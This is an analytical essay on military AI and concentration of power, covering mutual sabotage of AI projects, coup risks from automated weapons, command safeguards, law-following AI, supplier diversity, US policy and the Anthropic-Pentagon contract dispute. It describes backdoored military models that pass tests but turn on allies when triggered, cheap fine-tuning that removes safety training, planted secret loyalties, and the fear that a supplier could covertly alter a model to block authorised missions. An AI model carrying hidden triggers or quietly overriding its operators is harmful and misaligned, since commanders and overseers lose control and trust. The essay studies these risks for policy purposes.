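Foreign states might act before anyone has such weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. They expect the power that was falling behind to sabotage its rival's project, because the winner could develop weapons that nobody else could counter. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

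Sabotage could start with covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal is partly a forecast that states will behave this way and partly advice on making it less dangerous. It recommends that states discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that the threat differs from a nuclear one because it doesn't depend on retaliation. A state attacks to stop the project, and the attack can work even if the victim never learns who did it.

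The most basic objection is that states may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would concentrate on chips and data centres and could miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing than its American rivals. Spies could also mistake a new commercial data centre for a bid for dominance, and their government might then attack a harmless project. Spying good enough to prevent these mistakes would also be good enough to steal the technology, which gives each side another reason to keep the other's spies out.

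There is also no obvious red line. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, but companies hand over research gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state could keep taking small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading laboratory said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were keeping to such rules.

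Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. This is a fair point about a single dramatic act, but it is less convincing when applied to a research programme that gets a little more automated each week.

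Sabotage might also only slow a project down. Writing for MIRI, David Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, both sides continued their projects while sabotaging each other. Three RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the project would still take time and money. That would slow the state down, which is a much weaker result than deterring it.

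If small attacks don't work, a state has to threaten bigger ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once projects are well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will be left. Israel bombed a nuclear site in Iraq in 1981 and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing data centres in China or the United States, which both have them, would be far riskier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

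The temptation to attack depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence still works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of the race will either be completely dominated or suffer when the winner loses control of its AI. On that assumption waiting is never safe, whereas in a nuclear standoff it can be. But if Fearon is right, a country that fell behind would still have its missiles and would have much less reason to start a war over a data centre, though the danger of losing control of the AI would remain.

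Delaney puts rough odds on the forecast. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The figures are his own guesses, but a one-in-four chance is worth taking seriously, even though it is too low to rely on.

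Some of the critics would rather make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint.

### Would sabotage prevent a coup?

The proposal mostly doesn't cover seizures of power at home. It is meant to stop one state from dominating the others, and a ruler who automates his police doesn't pose that danger. He also doesn't need superintelligence, since facial recognition and cheap drones may be enough. A rival state might even welcome a coup if the new ruler promised to slow his country's AI development.

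Sabotage could disrupt the private build-up in Forethought's scenario, because that plan requires a huge lead in AI. Foreign spies might notice a company's sudden progress before its own government did. The spies' government would then have to choose between warning the company's government, attacking the company's data centres and trying to steal the technology. Only the warning would clearly be good for people in the company's country.

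The threat of sabotage could also make a coup easier. A government that feared foreign saboteurs would have good reason to move AI research into one guarded project and let fewer people see it. Forethought expects a few officials to gain exclusive access in this way. Delaney notes that people who favour mutual sabotage might want laboratories to stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals could observe the work and, if necessary, disrupt it. But a foreign agency that could break in to ruin a model might be able to make the model loyal to the agency instead, and Forethought wants very strong security partly to stop anyone from planting a secret loyalty in the AI.

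## Which rules and designs could keep control of automated weapons divided?

Foreign governments have little reason to stop a ruler who uses automated weapons only at home, so the most important restraints would have to be in the country's own weapons, chain of command and laws.

### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

A small number of people have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945, and nuclear states have developed safeguards that make an unauthorized or mistaken launch less likely. Torges, who warned that automation could leave an army with a single point of failure, divides these safeguards into three groups and suggests adapting them to military AI.

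He calls the first group integrity of command, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. American missile crews compare the codes in a launch order with codes in a safe. A drone could similarly check each order for a cryptographic signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It would then reject orders from a hacker who broke into the radio link but lacked the key. The signature would not stop a president who had the key.

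Containment limits the damage when somebody takes over a command post. An army could give each post the keys to only a small part of its drone fleet, much as a missile submarine's crew can reach only the missiles on board. It would also have to avoid using the same software everywhere. Suppose ten posts each control a tenth of the drones, a coup needs four posts, and plotters have a 10 percent chance of taking over each one independently. Their chance of getting at least four is about 1.3 percent, compared with 10 percent if one post controlled every drone. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that one flaw exposes all ten posts, the total rises to about 6 percent, most of it from the shared flaw.

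Soundness of command is a check on genuine orders from the top. It might require more than one party to agree before the force can act, or allow subordinates to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Of the three groups of safeguards, only this one would obstruct a self-coup by a leader with valid codes.

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits their control and usually needs their agreement. Questions about soundness can be unwelcome. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles for the US Air Force, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

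Commanders may resist even a lock on the weapons if it could slow their response. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force had kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros into the 1970s so that a code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A leader might still accept limits on an office that a rival could hold next. Legislators who expect to lose an election have the same reason to vote for such limits, and will probably find that easier before the weapons arrive than after a president has got used to commanding them.

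### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The two officers in a launch centre have to act together, but their job is to confirm that the order is authentic. In August 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. No law gave him the power to block a launch. The United States therefore has very little of the third kind, even though its nuclear safeguards are the most elaborate of any country's.

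The American nuclear chain of command includes officers who can object to an illegal order. General John Hyten, who then commanded the American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if a launch order was illegal. He expected that the president would then ask what would be legal, and that they would work out other options together. This might prevent a war crime, but a president planning a self-coup could use the same conversation to find an order that his officers would accept.

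Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless for seizing one's own capital, so the designers of their locks didn't have to guard against that. And they are kept in reserve, whereas an army at war might fly thousands of drones a day and could not get two signatures for each flight. It could require the second signature only for rare orders, such as flying armed drones over the capital or launching more than a tenth of the fleet at once. The second signatory would have to be somebody the leader couldn't dismiss, perhaps a judge or the head of the legislature. Generals would object, with some reason, that an invader might reach the capital while they waited for the second signature.

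Maintenance makes it harder to keep control divided, because drones at war need frequent updates and anyone who can install one may be able to remove a lock. An army would need to divide control over updates in the same way as control over orders.

### Machines that refuse

Davidson has argued that military AI could resist coups better than human soldiers do, if developers build it to refuse illegal orders. Officers may back the side they expect to win, and plotters can threaten their families or promise them government posts. These pressures wouldn't work on a machine that refused all illegal orders. If all of a ruler's machines followed that rule, the ruler would also have no willing units in reserve, whereas China's leaders did in 1989.

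In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to those people and indifferent to the law. They are especially concerned about agents that exercise government power.

A machine can follow the law only if it can tell what the law is, which is hardest in the disputes that matter. On 12 June 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had unlawfully taken control of California's National Guard, which he had sent to Los Angeles during protests. An appeals court suspended the ruling within hours, and the soldiers stayed where they were while the case continued. Machines in their place would have needed a rule for which court to follow and what to do until the dispute was settled.

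One possible rule is for automated weapons to shut down whenever two branches of government disagree. That would keep the machines out of a coup, but it would also give the advantage to whoever had human battalions or a private drone force. A foreign enemy might try to stage a constitutional dispute just before invading. Another rule is for the machines to keep doing whatever they were doing before the dispute began, which is safer if they were guarding a border than if they were already surrounding parliament.

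A drone may also lack the context to judge its orders. Torges's command network splits an order into many smaller ones as it passes down, so a drone may be told only to watch a road, and not that the road leads to parliament or that other drones are closing the remaining exits. An AI higher up would have the whole plan and could refuse it, but plotters would then need to corrupt only that AI. They could also lie to it. The Soviet plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and many Turkish conscripts said after the failed coup of 2016 that their officers had told them they were on an exercise. In Turkey, crowds could tell the soldiers what was really happening. A machine would need some source of information that its commander didn't control.

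Somebody could also tamper with a model's refusals. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes military models that behave normally in tests but turn on allied forces when a particular trigger appears. The same method could hide an exception to a rule against attacking the legislature. Simply removing the safety training may be cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining the model on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Developers have improved their defences since, but an army that owns a model and can retrain it doesn't have to get past them.

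Somebody has to write the rules that automated weapons follow. If a company writes them, its executives decide what the army may do. If the president's staff write them, they may put the president's orders first. A legislature has a better claim to write them, and it could publish them so that outsiders could check them. But machines that follow the law will restrain a ruler only where the law does. The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing two weeks before the killings of June 1989, and law-following machines might well have helped to enforce it.

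Giving automated weapons a short list of forbidden acts seems more promising than giving them a general instruction to follow the law. Designers might program them to reject orders to enter the legislature, detain judges or fire on unarmed people, whatever legal argument came with the order. Testers could check compliance with the list far more thoroughly than an AI's understanding of constitutional law. A patient ruler could work around the list, for example by closing newspapers and arresting opponents one at a time, so it would do much more to stop a sudden coup than a slow one.

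### Several suppliers, and somebody to inspect them

Buying from several companies lowers the risk from a supplier with a secret loyalty if a coup needs more machines than one company supplies, but raises it if one company's share is enough. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's machines, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of having a secret loyalty. If a coup needs two-thirds of the machines to obey the same plotters, two suppliers would have to conspire or be infiltrated by the same group, and the chance of that is at most about 0.12 percent. If a third of the machines is enough, the chance that at least one supplier can provide them is nearly 6 percent, about three times the risk of relying on a single company.

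The other suppliers' machines would also have to resist, and someone still free would need the authority to order them to. The suppliers would need to be independent of each other as well, because three makers of drones that all run the same AI model provide little more protection than one.

The United States is moving towards more suppliers for different reasons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, criticises dependence on single vendors and orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several. It also requires them to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

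That requirement is a good defence against a chief executive who wants an army, but it does nothing to stop a president who wants one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. In a self-coup, the president who heads that chain is the one seizing power. The memorandum defines the chain as one that exercises authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it forbids unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service.

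Independent auditors could test whether a system refuses forbidden orders, search it for hidden triggers, and check that the software on the drones is the software they inspected. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants armed forces to document every military use of AI so that investigators can audit it, and wants people with security clearance to be able to examine how the models reach their decisions. These checks would help expose poisoned data or a planted loyalty, provided the auditors had AI about as good as the supplier's. Records would be much less useful after a successful coup, because the new ruler would control the investigators. But an auditor who reported to the legislature and saw unusual orders as they went out might raise the alarm in time to stop a coup.

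### What legislators can withhold

Legislatures have long tried to control armies by putting time limits on their funding and legal powers. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, because the framers feared a standing army that no longer needed anyone's approval. After 1689, the law that let English officers punish mutineers expired after about a year unless Parliament renewed it, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost the legal means of disciplining his soldiers.

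Congress still uses this power. For 2027 the administration asked for nearly $69 billion of defence money as one-time mandatory spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would instead provide it as discretionary money, which Congress votes on every year, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee said its aim was stable funding, but the change would also give legislators another chance to attach conditions.

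Automation weakens this control because drones that have already been bought remain available when funding stops, whereas unpaid soldiers go home. A legislature could adapt the English law by requiring the drones' authorisation keys to expire unless it voted to renew them. The armed forces would strongly object, since a deadlocked legislature could ground the fleet during a war. An executive that controlled the software could also remove the expiry date. The rule might work for drones stationed at home, where a delay would do less harm.

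The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will be an early test of legislators' influence. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and Vincent reports that officials plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. The memo she obtained says that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Officials evidently think they can build much of the command without a new law.

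### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Besides its vague requirement for human judgment, the January 2023 version requires most new weapons that choose their own targets to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Designers also have to reduce the risk that a weapon attacks the wrong thing or falls under someone else's control.

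When the directive came out, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Just Security interprets it as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never plainly stated that it has none in use. Under Trump's June memorandum, the Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive and must then review it every year.

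In Torges's terms, the directive mostly concerns integrity of command, along with reliability and the laws of war. It has no safeguard against a president who uses the weapons to stay in power. The officials who approve new weapons all serve under the president, who can replace them, and a defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to armed drones owned by the police or the border service.

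A law would be harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would put the "human judgment" requirement and the review process into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop each system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

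Stored records of targets would make misuse easier to prove, and a working off switch would make it easier to interrupt. But the operators and commanders who gave the order would also control the switch. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. The testing office may also struggle to check the systems, because the administration proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

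### The talks in Geneva

The November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on treaty negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because they work by consensus, one country can hold up the rest again when the experts present their draft.

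Even a strong treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might not cover a ruler who used drones to kill demonstrators. States extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". Human rights law would still apply to such killings. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for stricter rules in war than in policing, since it bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it.

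The talks and the American directive could both help indirectly. If a rule required a person to approve each attack, armies would have to keep employing people who could refuse, and might buy fewer weapons that can attack without approval. A ruler could break such a rule quickly if the approval step were only a software setting, but would find it much harder if the army had never bought weapons that could attack without it.

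### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a few months in 2026, the most visible limit on the American military's use of AI was a clause in a contract with Anthropic. The company had signed it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. They could not use its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of the court's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

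In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February because of the worries about reliability and oversight that Amodei explained to CBS. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk the next day and made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by early September.

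The Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier that could decide which lawful missions its software would perform, and it feared that Anthropic might enforce its views through the product itself.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held one designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to keep contractors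 from using it in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

Katsas's reasoning about what a company could do is hard to dismiss. A supplier that can quietly alter a military model to block a mission it dislikes could use the same access to make the model serve the supplier. Forethought worries about this access too. But Anthropic had asked for a written limit that the Pentagon knew about before it signed, which is much less dangerous.

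### Does a company's veto divide power or move it?

A contractual veto divides power as long as the company can only decline to help. The president would then need the company's software to seize power, and the company would need the president's army. But if executives can switch the software off in the middle of an operation or change what it does without telling anyone, the veto shifts power to the company, and unelected executives share command of the army.

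The June memorandum opposes both arrangements. It denies companies a hidden switch, which makes a corporate coup less likely. It also orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes these as firms that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Ending their contracts removes an outside party that could have refused the president.

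A company's veto was never very strong, because the government could look for another supplier. Suppose five companies can do the work and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Using several suppliers protects an army from one disloyal company, but it also makes each honest company's refusal less effective.

There is also little reason to trust the people who would hold the veto. Nobody votes for a chief executive, investors may want the contract, and a new owner could drop the condition. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, the Pentagon could not avoid them by hiring a different company. A president with a loyal majority could still repeal the law, but he would have to do so publicly and before he had the machines to help him.
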